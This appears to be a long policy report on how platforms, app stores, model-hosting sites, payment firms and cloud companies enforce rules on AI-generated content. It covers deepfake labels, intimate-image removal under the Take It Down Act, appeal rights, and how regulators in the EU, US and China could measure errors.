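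The official evaluation did not settle the question either. The Bundesregierung (2020), Germany's federal government, based its report to parliament on an expert opinion, the platforms' reports and information from the enforcement agency. The expert had surveyed platforms and other organisations and studied court decisions and press coverage. According to a parliamentary question from the FDP-Fraktion (2021), the liberal party's group in parliament, the government found no signs of systematic over-removal. The expert had called claims of over-removal mere speculation without a full review of the content. But without that review, it was equally speculative to say that platforms were not removing too much.

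*An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden*, a later study by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, did examine deleted posts. It covers almost 1.3 million comments from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in the summer of 2023, of which 43,497 disappeared within two weeks. Legal experts judged that between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were lawful, depending on the country and platform. Germany had the highest shares, at 99.7% on Facebook and 98.9% on YouTube. The think tank suggests that fear of NetzDG fines could be the reason.

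The study is weak evidence for that explanation. The researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment, and platforms delete lawful spam regardless of the law. The deletion rates also don't fit the explanation well. On Facebook, 0.58% of comments disappeared in Germany, compared with 1.19% in France. YouTube's German rate was 11.46%, but according to Griffin a 2021 amendment had largely exempted video platforms based outside Germany.

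NetzDG's design may explain why it did not lead to mass removals. The authorities could fine a platform for a systematically poor complaints procedure but not for a single wrong decision, so a platform risked very little by ignoring one valid complaint. Griffin adds that removing all reported content unchecked would arguably have broken the platform's duty to check whether it was illegal. Platforms may still have removed too much from certain communities or too many posts of certain types, which an average removal rate would not show. The Digital Services Act also focuses on a platform's systems, whereas the FTC could try to penalise a platform for each request it ignores.

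### False requests under the Take It Down Act

False requests under the Take It Down Act are easy to make because platforms do not have to check who is asking. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the Act also sets no penalty for a knowingly false request. Free-speech campaigners have raised this problem, and an article from NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, also says that the Act has no safeguards against false or malicious complaints.

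Suppose a woman sells nude photographs of herself online, and a former partner sends a request in her name to remove one. The request includes a signed statement that the image is not consensual, and nothing in the picture contradicts it. After the platform removes the photograph, the Act gives her no right to have it restored, even if she can prove who she is.

As of early December 2026, no confirmed case of abuse through a false removal request seems to be public. This is only weak evidence that such abuse is rare, because the Act does not require platforms to tell uploaders why their images were removed. Uploaders may never learn that a request was false.

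So far there are only predictions. Pfefferkorn, writing in Techdirt, called the TAKE IT DOWN Act "a recipe for rampant abuse" and thought queer and trans people and sex workers were especially at risk. She also noted that President Trump had vowed to use the Act against unflattering speech about him. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) likewise predicts that people will use the Act's removal process against legitimate content.

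Copyright law gives these predictions some support. Butler (2026) alleges in *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth* that politicians have used copyright notices to remove critical news from search results. Urban and colleagues mention that YouTube took down several of John McCain's campaign advertisements in October 2008, shortly before the presidential election. However, political material often includes clips that someone else owns, so a copyright claim can look plausible. A request to remove a campaign advertisement as an intimate image would not look plausible to anyone at the platform who looked at the advertisement.

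### Supporters and critics of the removal duty

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, argues that the removal duty could reach almost any image with intimate or sexual content, and that people will use it against lawful satire and journalism. Supporters can reply that a platform should be able to safely reject a request about a fully dressed politician, since the Act requires only reasonable compliance. This is a good answer for companies that check each request, but not for those that find it cheaper to remove everything reported to them.

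The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, joined EFF in signing the letter of objection to the Senate. When Congress passed the Act, CDT called it a missed opportunity to help victims and said its good intentions did not outweigh its dangers to speech and privacy. One reply is that victims had already tried relying on platforms' voluntary policies, which the experiment on X suggests could fail badly.

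The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which represents victims of image-based abuse, supports only part of the Act. In 2025 it welcomed the federal criminal ban, which it had long called for, but warned that the removal duty could be misused and could fail victims. It feared that false reports would bury genuine ones, and that platforms on good terms with the administration would ignore complaints. Supporters could answer that uneven enforcement still gives victims more than they had before. Nobody can yet say whether false reports are a serious burden, because platforms have not published the numbers.

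The Act's supporters stress the harm done by every extra day an image stays online. Techdirt accepts part of this case, noting that victims fear an employer or a new partner will find the images by searching for their name. Technology companies also backed the Act, and Miers describes their support as overwhelming. Their support is weak evidence about the risk to users' speech, because large companies can afford to comply and the Act protects them if they remove too much.

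The Regulatory Review suggests that Congress may have left out a counter-notice, a formal way for the uploader to contest the removal, to avoid harming victims a second time. This concern has some basis, because a counter-notice under copyright law gives the complainant the uploader's name and address. One service told Urban and colleagues that allegedly abusive ex-husbands had sent copyright complaints about their former wives' pictures to try to get the women's addresses. But a platform could allow appeals without giving either person the other's details, and keep the image offline while it considers the uploader's evidence.

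### Genuine work with an AI label

A wrong label does less damage than a wrongful removal because people can still see the post. But they may not believe it, which matters a great deal if the post shows a crime or if a professional photographer posted it.

In 2024 Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on pictures whose metadata indicated the use of AI. Photographers complained that the label was appearing on real photographs, some with only minor retouching. The metadata was often accurate, because the photographer had used an AI editing tool, but the label implied that AI had made the whole picture. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July, and in September it moved the notice for pictures edited with AI into a menu.

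Meta could improve its labels by rewording them, but more accurate detection would not have solved its problem. In China, by contrast, platforms have flagged writing and drawings by people who say they used no AI. An illustrator there needs a way to prove that a person made the drawing.

The same reasoning applies to labels as to removals, and a wrong label probably harms the platform even less. Chinese regulators have punished companies over missing labels, but none of their published cases seems to involve a wrong one. A platform can also add a "suspected" notice without claiming to know that a post is synthetic. If regulators pushed for more complete labelling but didn't check for wrong labels, platforms would have good reason to lower the score at which their classifiers flag a post, and more genuine work would get the notice.

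There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of AI labels that are wrong. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, cites an analysis of COVID-19 warnings on TikTok. Of the videos researchers examined by hand, 37.3% were benign but had a warning, and 7.7% were harmful or misleading but had none. These rates do not apply to AI labels, but they show that a platform can add too many labels and still miss posts that need one.

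Sekwenz also warns that platforms could demote or remove authentic content if they misclassify it. Instagram's new penalty makes this concern more practical, because the company may stop recommending a photographer if it mistakes their real picture for an unlabelled AI image.

YouTube has the simplest remedy for classifier mistakes, because creators can usually remove the label by changing their answer about AI use, without proving anything. Creators cannot remove labels that YouTube bases on C2PA metadata, so if the metadata is wrong, YouTube has to correct the mistake.

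### How users can contest a decision

The Digital Services Act gives users the most complete safeguards. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes or restricts a post must normally tell the uploader why, which rule it applied and whether it used automated tools. Article 20 gives the uploader at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, and the platform cannot leave the decision entirely to software. Someone whose request to remove a post was refused can use the same procedure. Either person can then go to an independent dispute body under Article 21, though its decisions are not binding. Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21, but not from giving reasons.

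It is less clear whether a user can contest an AI label in this way. The right to complain covers restrictions on a post's visibility, and a label does not necessarily make a post harder to find. But Sekwenz shows that platforms report some labels as visibility restrictions in the EU's database of moderation decisions. A user could reasonably argue that a platform that reports a label as a restriction should also accept a complaint about it.

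China's Civil Code also has a counter-notice procedure. The platform forwards a complaint to the uploader, who can reply with a statement and preliminary evidence that the post infringes nobody's rights. The platform must lift any restriction on the post if the complainant does not sue or go to the authorities within a reasonable time. This procedure covers disputes about private rights, such as the use of someone's likeness, so it offers little to a user whose post the platform removed as a rumour or as obscene. Separate rules on recommendation algorithms require platforms to give users a way to appeal, but the labelling measures set no procedure for contesting a "suspected" notice.

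| Law | Must the platform tell the uploader? | Can the uploader contest the removal? | What happens after a false complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | No | No right to appeal | The Act sets no penalty |
| US copyright law | Yes, if it hosts the material | Yes, by counter-notice | The sender may owe damages if the falsehood was deliberate |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, with reasons | Yes, to the platform and then to a dispute body | The platform must suspend people who often send clearly unfounded complaints |
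| China's Civil Code | Yes, by forwarding the complaint | Yes, by counter-notice | The complainant is liable for the harm caused |

A platform can choose to offer appeals against removals under the Take It Down Act. But if it refuses to restore a lawful image, the uploader will struggle to win in court, because both the Act and Section 230 protect removals made in good faith.

Formal rights may also have little effect if people are afraid to use them. Urban and colleagues questioned services and copyright owners, and only one reported more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Many reported none. Users who sent a counter-notice had to identify themselves to the complainant, risk a lawsuit and wait about two weeks for the material to return. A complaint under Article 20 should be less frightening because the uploader deals with the platform, not whoever reported the material.

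Penalties for false complaints have a similar weakness. American courts have set a high standard of proof for false copyright notices, and the damages rarely justify a lawsuit. Urban and colleagues recommended higher penalties and a requirement for senders to declare, under penalty of perjury, that their claims are accurate. A similar rule for intimate images would discourage some malicious requests, but it might also frighten genuine victims who were unsure how to fill in the form. The EU's rule on suspending people who repeatedly send false requests is less likely to put victims off, but it would not stop a former partner who sent a single false request.

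## How can regulators tell whether a platform complies?

A regulator can easily check whether a platform has an AI label or a complaints form, but it is much harder to find out how many deepfakes the platform missed, or how many genuine posts it labelled or removed by mistake. Regulators in China, the EU and the United States don't seem to publish figures for either kind of error.

| Regulator | Where its information comes from | What it mostly misses |
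|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Inspections, campaigns and platforms' own reports | AI posts that nobody flagged; wrong notices |
| European Commission | Risk reports, outside audits and statements of reasons | Labels that platforms don't report; posts their software missed |
| National authorities under the AI Act | Complaints, and documents or data they request | How very large platforms treat the content |
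| US Federal Trade Commission | Victims' complaints and its own investigations | Images nobody reported; lawful images wrongly removed |

The CAC has the most direct approach, because it can inspect a service, summon the company and order corrections. But it publishes mostly totals and selected examples, so outsiders can't tell whether a campaign found most of the missing labels or only the obvious ones. The state broadcaster's upload test was more informative because it identified two platforms that did not ask for a tag, though it did not check whether a platform would notice a false tag.

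The FTC learns about problems mainly from victims. A complaint about a specific image is good evidence that one request failed. But the agency doesn't hear about requests that platforms handled properly, so it can't calculate a failure rate from complaints. Its complaint form is meant for people who want an image taken down, not for someone whose lawful photograph was removed after a false request. The FTC could fill some of these gaps with its general power to order companies to file special reports, which it can use without accusing them of wrongdoing.

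The European Commission receives the most paperwork. Each very large platform must give it a yearly risk assessment and a report by an outside auditor paid by the platform. An auditor can check whether the company follows its own labelling procedure, but EU law sets no minimum share of deepfakes that a platform must label, so the auditor has no threshold to check against. Rijsbosch and colleagues add that neither the Digital Services Act nor its public guidance specifies which detection methods to use or how to deal with wrong labels.

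### Who supervises what in the EU?

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission enforces the risk duties of very large platforms, while national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators supervise smaller ones. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises AI systems built into very large platforms and most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. National market surveillance authorities handle most other cases, including nearly all those involving deployers.

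| Possible breach | Law | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Grok produces a video without an embedded mark | AI Act, Article 50(2) | AI Office |
| A small company's image app, built on another firm's model, adds no mark | AI Act, Article 50(2) | National authority |
| A political campaign posts a deepfake without a label | AI Act, Article 50(4) | National authority |
| A very large platform does little about unlabelled deepfakes | Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | European Commission |
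| A small forum ignores complaints about illegal images | Digital Services Act, Article 16 | National Digital Services Coordinator |

These supervisors have strong formal powers. The AI Office can enter a company's premises, examine its records, question its staff and order it to give access to its AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, national authorities can monitor systems remotely and obtain documents, data sets and source code. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authorities.

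Some EU countries may have no authority to complain to. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 had named both kinds of authority that the AI Act requires, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the law. Another 12, including Germany and France, had made partial progress, and six had named none. The count slightly understates how ready countries are to enforce labelling, because one of the two kinds only approves the bodies that certify AI products. Spain, for example, had a market surveillance authority but counted as partial because it had not settled the other appointment.

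### Where a case can fall between two laws

Suppose the mayor's opponents use Grok to make the bribe video in Post A and post it on X without a label. The AI Office would check whether Grok marked the file. A national authority would deal with the campaign's failure to label the video, and the Commission officials who enforce the Digital Services Act would look at how X manages the risk. Even if all three do their jobs well, they might not find out why this video reached viewers unlabelled.

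A national authority that suspects a problem with Grok cannot take up the case itself and must send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, and an election could easily be over by then.

The officials also cannot freely share evidence, even within the Commission. The amended AI Act lets the AI Office use evidence from an investigation only for the purposes of that Act. Its preamble says that information obtained under either law can be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If AI Office inspectors found that X was deleting Grok's marks at upload, the officials investigating X's risk management would probably have to obtain the same evidence again. The restriction protects companies that hand over information for one purpose from being punished for another, but it is likely to slow cases like this one.

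For AI systems built into very large platforms, the preamble makes the platform's own risk reports and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing the system, so the company doesn't have to report everything twice. This arrangement works badly if the company leaves the system out of its reports, as X did with Grok in the risk reports that Vergnolle examined. The AI Office can still investigate, but it would have to find the problem some other way.

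Enforcement can also be split between the two laws when a platform's label is poorly designed. The European Commission says that deployers can use a platform's labelling tool to meet their duty under Article 50 if the result is clear to viewers, but that they remain responsible for the label. If an advertising agency ticks the AI box on a platform that shows the notice only in a menu, the agency could be in breach because of the platform's design. A national authority could fine the agency, but it would need the Commission to take up the design with the platform under the Digital Services Act.

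### What the DSA Transparency Database can't measure

The DSA Transparency Database is a public collection of the statements of reasons that platforms must give users when they restrict content. It seems to be of limited use for checking how platforms treat AI-generated posts. The database has a "synthetic media" tag, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only two of the four platforms they studied, Instagram and X, seemed to use it. They also found no way to filter those platforms' entries for labelling decisions.

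Between January 2025 and September 2026, Instagram applied the tag to 9.31% of its statements. In 99.97% of the tagged cases, it had removed the content or shown it to fewer people. These figures do not show either that Instagram almost never labels AI content or that it removes such content on a huge scale.

Platforms have to file statements about restrictions, but a label that does not change a post's visibility may not count as a restriction. The database of these statements therefore leaves out most labels. Suppose a platform labels 900,000 AI-generated posts and removes another 100,000 as scams. If it files statements for all the removals but only 30 of the labels, removals make up 99.97% of its statements, even though it labelled nine times as many posts as it removed.

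The figure can't measure over-removal either, because the tag describes the content, not the reason for the decision. Instagram may have removed an AI-generated picture because it was fraudulent or pornographic, as it would have removed a photograph. The database also doesn't show whether the decision was right. Estimating over-removal would require reviewing a sample of the removed posts, which are no longer public.

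When Sekwenz examined the database's dashboard on 30 April 2026, it showed a count of labelled content across all platforms. Of 153 million statements tagged as synthetic media since September 2023, about 130 million were for removals, 19 million for demotions and only 1.42 million for labels. Facebook, Instagram and Threads, all owned by Meta, filed about 98% of the tagged statements, so the totals mostly reflect how one company fills in the form. Sekwenz warns that the figures count statements, not separate posts, and do not measure how often platforms label AI content outside the database.

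Other evidence also suggests that most labels are missing from the count. If Instagram's 99.97% figure also held for the period Sekwenz studied, Instagram would account for fewer than 10,000 of the 1.42 million reported labels. Yet about a third of the Instagram posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected carried a label. TikTok does not seem to use the tag, so its labels, which number in the billions worldwide, are missing too.

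### Why outside researchers have to scrape

Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data. Platforms mostly do this through research interfaces, which let approved researchers request posts and information about them. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested how complete the data from these interfaces is. They used automated accounts to record over 4,000 posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then searched for the same posts through the official interfaces.

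Researchers in one study could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts in their sample. The Instagram figure is partly out of date. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, but it has since lowered the minimum to 100, which would have excluded only 2.5% of the posts in the sample.

A more lasting problem for anyone studying labels is that platforms' research interfaces leave out some of the data about each post. For one Instagram post, the user's browser received 236 pieces of data, but Meta's research interface supplied only 100. Some of the missing fields seem to record AI detection, judging by their names, which Bekavac and Mayer had to rely on because Meta does not document the fields. TikTok's interface also left out internal labels and flags.

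Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore scraped the four platforms, using software to copy the data that an ordinary user's browser receives. This gave them the labels, but on X and YouTube they could not reliably tell whether the creator or the platform had added a label. A company can make this kind of audit harder by changing its page code, which scrapers depend on, or by threatening to enforce its terms, which often forbid scraping.

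Neither method works well for posts that have disappeared. When Bekavac and Mayer checked their TikTok sample again in March 2025, only 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. They could not tell whether TikTok had removed the missing posts or users had deleted or hidden them. TikTok also requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything that is no longer available through its interface, so they may have to delete the evidence needed to judge a removal.

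The Commission has begun to act on these complaints. In 2025 it fined X, partly for giving researchers too little access, and it has preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok broke the same rule. A fuller research interface would help, but it would still not show posts that platforms had already removed.

### Why a count is not a success rate

TikTok said in a Digital Services Act risk report that it had labelled over 4 million AI-generated videos within a year. Yet in their June 2025 searches, Stanusch and colleagues found only one label that TikTok itself had applied.

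Both can be true. If TikTok had 5 million AI-generated videos that year, labelling 4 million of them would be an excellent result. If it had 400 million, it labelled only 1%, and a random sample of 140 AI videos, the number in the study, would on average include one or two that TikTok had labelled. Search results are not a random sample, so the study can't show which is closer to the truth. TikTok's total can't either, because it doesn't include the videos TikTok missed.

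A total also hides wrong labels. The two invented platforms below both report a million labels.

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels reported | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| AI posts correctly labelled | 950,000 | 600,000 |
| Genuine posts wrongly labelled | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| AI posts with no label | 50,000 | 5,400,000 |
| Share of AI posts labelled | 95% | 10% |
| Share of labels that are wrong | 5% | 40% |

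A regulator that saw only the first row would rate the companies equally. It might even prefer Platform 2 if that company's total were growing faster, but the growth could just mean that users were posting more AI content or that the classifier was flagging more genuine photographs. China's campaign totals have the same weakness, because millions of removals could reflect thorough enforcement, careless enforcement or a very large problem.

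### What a sound test would need

A better test would use files whose origin the regulator knows. Every few months, the regulator would upload AI images and videos from many tools, some untouched and others cropped, compressed or recorded from a screen. It would also upload genuine photographs, which the audits so far have mostly left out, to see how many the platform wrongly labelled as AI-generated. If the platform labelled none of 300 genuine photographs, its true error rate for similar pictures would probably be below 1%.

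The regulator would need to use different accounts and devices, and change the files each time so that platforms could not learn to recognise them. It should also delete the fakes quickly to avoid misleading real users; Rijsbosch and colleagues deleted theirs after 24 hours.

Test uploads show how a platform handles those files, but not how many deepfakes its users see. To estimate that, the regulator would need a random sample of real posts from the platform's own records, including removed posts. Two people would check whether each post was a deepfake without seeing its label. If they found 200 deepfakes among 10,000 posts and 80 of them had labels, the labelling rate would be 40%, with a likely range of about 33% to 47%. At two minutes per post each, the work would take about 670 hours in total, which a regulator could manage.

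If only one post in 1,000 were a deepfake, the same sample would contain about ten deepfakes, too few for a useful estimate. The regulator could then sample more posts about subjects such as wars and elections, and adjust the results for the oversampling. Coders would miss fewer of the most convincing fakes if the regulator also obtained the original uploads and any metadata attached to them.

Coders also can't always tell whether a person made a drawing, so the test should include what creators say. Platforms could publish how many people appeal against a label or removal, how many succeed and how long decisions take. If a platform applied a million labels and 600 creators won appeals, at least 600 labels were wrong, but the true number could be far higher because many people never appeal. The regulator could get a better estimate by asking a random sample of labelled creators for drafts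 or original files.

Upload tests are not practical for intimate deepfakes. The FTC could instead take a random sample of removal requests from a platform's records, check how long each removal took, and have trained staff review both the refusals and the removals. The staff review would require the platform to keep secure copies of some removed images, which victims might reasonably oppose. The FTC could check response times without the platform keeping any images.

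Even an accurate error rate would not show whether a platform had broken the law. Rijsbosch and colleagues say their audit does not assess legal compliance, partly because the Digital Services Act's expectations for labels are still open to interpretation. But comparing platforms can show what is technically possible. In their upload test, Instagram, TikTok and X all labelled a Grok video that YouTube missed, so YouTube would find it hard to argue that no available technology could have recognised it as AI-generated.

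## Should other AI rules be enforced through intermediaries?

Intermediaries other than social media platforms can also enforce AI rules. App stores, sites that host AI models and payment firms already influence which AI tools people can easily get, and the US government has proposed making cloud companies report large training runs. Legal scholars studied this kind of enforcement long before generative AI, and their work suggests some tests for when it is likely to succeed.

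### When should a third party be responsible?

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. An accountant who could refuse to approve a client's false accounts is an example. Kraakman argued that this "gatekeeper liability" makes sense under four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
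2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to intervene.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Reliable prevention is hard, because an accountant's refusal stops a fraud only if the client can't hire a more obliging accountant. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) expresses doubt that policymakers can often be confident that all the conditions for gatekeeper liability are met. Gatekeeper liability supplements penalties on individuals and companies, so it is worth having only if the combination deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives.

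*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship between a regulator, an intermediary and a target. In China's labelling system, for example, the CAC is the regulator, Douyin is an intermediary and the person uploading a video is the target. The paper also counts auditors and campaign groups as intermediaries. Regulators use intermediaries for skills, access, independence or public trust that the regulators lack.

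The arrangement can fail when one of the three parties comes to dominate another, which Abbott and colleagues call capture. A factory that pays its own inspector can threaten to hire a different one. A regulator can also become so dependent on an intermediary's expertise that the intermediary in effect writes the rules.

*A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) makes a different criticism, that Kraakman's approach concentrates on the misconduct a gatekeeper could prevent and pays little attention to the rights of the people it controls. This matters more online, where a gatekeeper may decide what people can say or read without the duties that bind a public authority.

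These theories suggest five tests for giving an intermediary an AI rule to enforce:

1. Can it detect the breach?
2. Can it act in a way that prevents the harm?
3. Do its incentives favour accurate enforcement?
4. Can the regulator check its work?
5. Can people get its mistakes corrected?

Kraakman's conditions are the basis for testing whether an intermediary can detect violations, can act on them and has an incentive to do so. The risk of capture is a reason for the regulator to check the intermediary's work, and Laidlaw's criticism is a reason to give people a way to correct mistakes.

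### The tests applied to labels and removals

| Test | AI video with no marks | First report of an intimate image | Later copies of that image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Only an estimate | Yes, if the report is honest | Usually, by hash matching |
| Action | Can add a label | Can remove it from its own service | Can block it at upload |
| Incentives | Penalties for missing labels but rarely for wrong ones | Depend on the risk of a penalty | Fairly good, because matching is cheap |
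| Checking | Needs test uploads and random samples | Needs a sample of requests | Can use altered copies of a harmless test image |
| Correction | Depends on the platform | No right under the Take It Down Act | One correction can clear every copy |

Copies are the easiest case because someone has already decided that the image should be removed, and the software only has to recognise it. No one has yet made that decision about an unmarked video such as Post A.

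If the first decision was wrong, a platform with good records can fix it by deleting one entry from its list and restoring the copies. A classifier's mistakes are harder to correct together because each may have a different cause.

### App stores

An app store can reject an AI tool before it reaches the public, and Article 7 of China's labelling measures relies on this power. According to AGORA's translation, the store must ask a developer to say whether its app provides generative AI services and, if it does, check the materials on labelling. A regulator can easily audit this check by asking the store for the documents. However, the documents show only what the developer promises, and the app can change after approval.

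Apple and Google both prohibit nudification apps, but campaigners keep finding them in the companies' app stores. In January 2026, Campaign for Accountability counted 55 on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store (*TTP Report*, 2026). In April, it found that the stores' own advertisements and search suggestions were leading people to such apps. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Pal (2026) reported in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* that Apple then removed several.

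Three months later, the stores were still offering such apps to children. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project set up four accounts for an invented 13-year-old boy, two with each company, and turned on parental controls for one of each pair. Its researchers ran 14 searches and tested the first 15 apps from each, using AI-generated pictures of fictional women. They found 135 apps that could undress someone or put them in a sexual video. Parental controls made little difference, because both stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps.

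Together, the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads, but this doesn't show how many people used them to undress someone. The searches included ordinary terms such as "AI photo editor", so many of the downloads probably came from people who only wanted to edit a photograph. For the same reason, the rise from about 100 apps in January to 135 in October doesn't prove that the problem grew.

Some developers deceive the reviewers. According to yam News (2026), a Taiwanese news site, AI Forensics linked 444 apps to a single network, including some that posed as hairstyle or pet-portrait tools. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the researcher Paul Bouchaud, who told WIRED that each newly installed app sends information such as the user's country and language to a server, which selects either the innocent or the explicit version. Arriving through an advertisement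 on one of Meta's services seems to trigger the explicit version, while a reviewer who installs the app in the ordinary way sees only the innocent one.

On 11 September 2026, 27 of the 444 apps were still on Google Play and 21 were in Apple's store. Apple told WIRED that the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers later changed the web content the apps loaded. Apple removed 19 after WIRED supplied the network's web domains. Google had removed most of the apps in its store before WIRED asked. Tsai, a software developer, concludes that App Review can police this kind of deception only after it has happened.

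That seems right about the first review, but the stores could do more afterwards. AI Forensics found the network by following website settings and advertisements from one app to another. Apple and Google also have developers' account and payment records, so they should be able to find such links more easily than a nonprofit.

App stores have mixed incentives to enforce the rules. Campaign for Accountability points out that they earn money from advertisements and from a share of in-app payments. But the apps in its April report had made only $122 million in total, which is trivial for two companies of this size, so the commission alone is a weak explanation for poor enforcement. Popular photo editors that can also undress people may be a bigger difficulty. Removing one would annoy millions of customers who use it for something else, and both stores might prefer to wait for the developer to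 fix it.

Removal also has limited effect. Tech Transparency Project found that apps already on its test phones kept working after the stores had removed them.

Strict enforcement can hurt honest developers. Tsai quotes Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, on a developer of an AI photo app whose account Apple closed for allegedly misleading behaviour. According to Shoemaker, Apple's letter named no app, version, date or screenshot. He adds that a separate fraud team used to decide such cases, but reviewers who find a developer annoying now seem to impose the penalty themselves. This is one critic's account, but developers can hardly appeal against an accusation without knowing what it is.

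In 2025, the American states of Utah and Texas passed laws that also require app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. A federal judge blocked the Texas law that December, shortly before it was due to take effect, and Texas appealed. Age checks would stop a child from pretending to be an adult, but they would not have solved the problem in the October test, because the accounts already gave the boy's age as 13 and the stores had the wrong information about the apps.

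### Model-hosting sites

Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai let people upload AI models for others to download. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, explain why a model is harder to moderate than a post. A model can contain content, such as pictures memorised from its training data, but it is also a tool with many possible uses. A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but a model's output depends on what its user asks for.

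A host could judge a model by its intended use, by misuse that has already happened, or by misuse that seems likely. The developer's description of the intended use is the easiest evidence to check but also the easiest to fake. Proof of misuse may come after thousands of people have downloaded the model. If the host acts on likely misuse, it needs technical experts and may block general-purpose models used mostly for lawful work.

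In 2022, Hugging Face had to decide whether to keep a language model online, and it had no policy for such decisions. The researcher Yannic Kilcher had trained the model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan board known for far-right hate, then used it to post over 30,000 messages there before uploading it to Hugging Face. The company's chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with more warnings and without the tools that made it easy to run, but staff eventually blocked access completely.

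GitHub acted faster against copies of DeepNude, a program that edited photographs of women to make them look naked. It removed several in 2019, but Gorwa and Veale still found copies there in the autumn of 2023.

By 2023, Civitai, which specialises in image models, had rules against sexual images of real people. It promised that a human would review images made on the site with any model marked as representing a real person. But the review depended on uploaders marking their models honestly, so it had the same weakness as creator disclosure on social media. The site also let users offer "bounties" for models of specific people.

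Neither of the main EU laws fitted these companies well. GitHub reported only 11 or 12 million monthly users in the EU in August 2023, too few for the Digital Services Act's heaviest duties. Counting visitors also understates a model host's importance, because one developer can download a model and build an app for millions of people. Gorwa and Veale found that the AI Act did not treat hosts as either developers or users of the models. California's AB 853 will start to address this kind of gap in January 2027, but only by requiring generators to add marks.

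Hosts also lose control of a model once someone downloads it. When Civitai tightened its rules, one user reported spending an hour saving models of celebrities before the site could delete them.

### Payment firms

In May 2025, Civitai's card processor demanded changes, and the site imposed restrictions that its own rules had not. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai banned content showing incest, self-harm and several fetishes. Civitai also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from it.

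Civitai's card processor left anyway. *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users that card payments would stop on 23 May, and an update added that the processor had pulled out a day early without warning. Civitai then banned models designed to imitate real people, which it said was required to continue talks with other payment companies. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Civitai also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe. President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act that week, so it is hard to separate the law's effect from that of the payment firms.

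The models remained available after the ban. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort by users to download them from Civitai and upload them to Hugging Face. Other users moved their models to another site, Tensor.Art, which announced its own restrictions that July, also under pressure from payment firms.

A payment firm has great power over a business but knows little about what happens there. It can see that a customer bought credits on Civitai, but not what pictures the customer made with them. It therefore relies on journalists, complaints and the site's published rules, and its main sanction is to cut off the entire business. This is why the processor's demands covered whole categories of content, some of it lawful, as well as models of real people.

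Payment firms also don't always use their power to protect victims. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* found that Stripe refused to serve sex workers while processing payments for sites used to make sexual images of people without their consent. A firm that is mainly protecting its reputation will act on what becomes embarrassing, which may not be what does the most harm.

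By October 2025 Civitai had created a separate site that accepted cards and allowed only safe-for-work content. The main site stayed "freedom-first", so one effect of the payment processor's pressure was that people paid for different content on different sites. No regulator supervised this, and Civitai never publicly named the processor, so its users had nobody to appeal to if they thought the processor had gone too far.

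### Cloud companies

Cloud companies rent out the computers that many developers use to train AI models. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports. The proposal is therefore an example of how such a duty might work, but it doesn't provide evidence of how effective the duty would be.

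Large training runs are easier to notice than most misuse because they need so much computing power. The order initially set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a customer renting 20,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 145 days. The company renting out the chips would certainly know about a rental that large and long.

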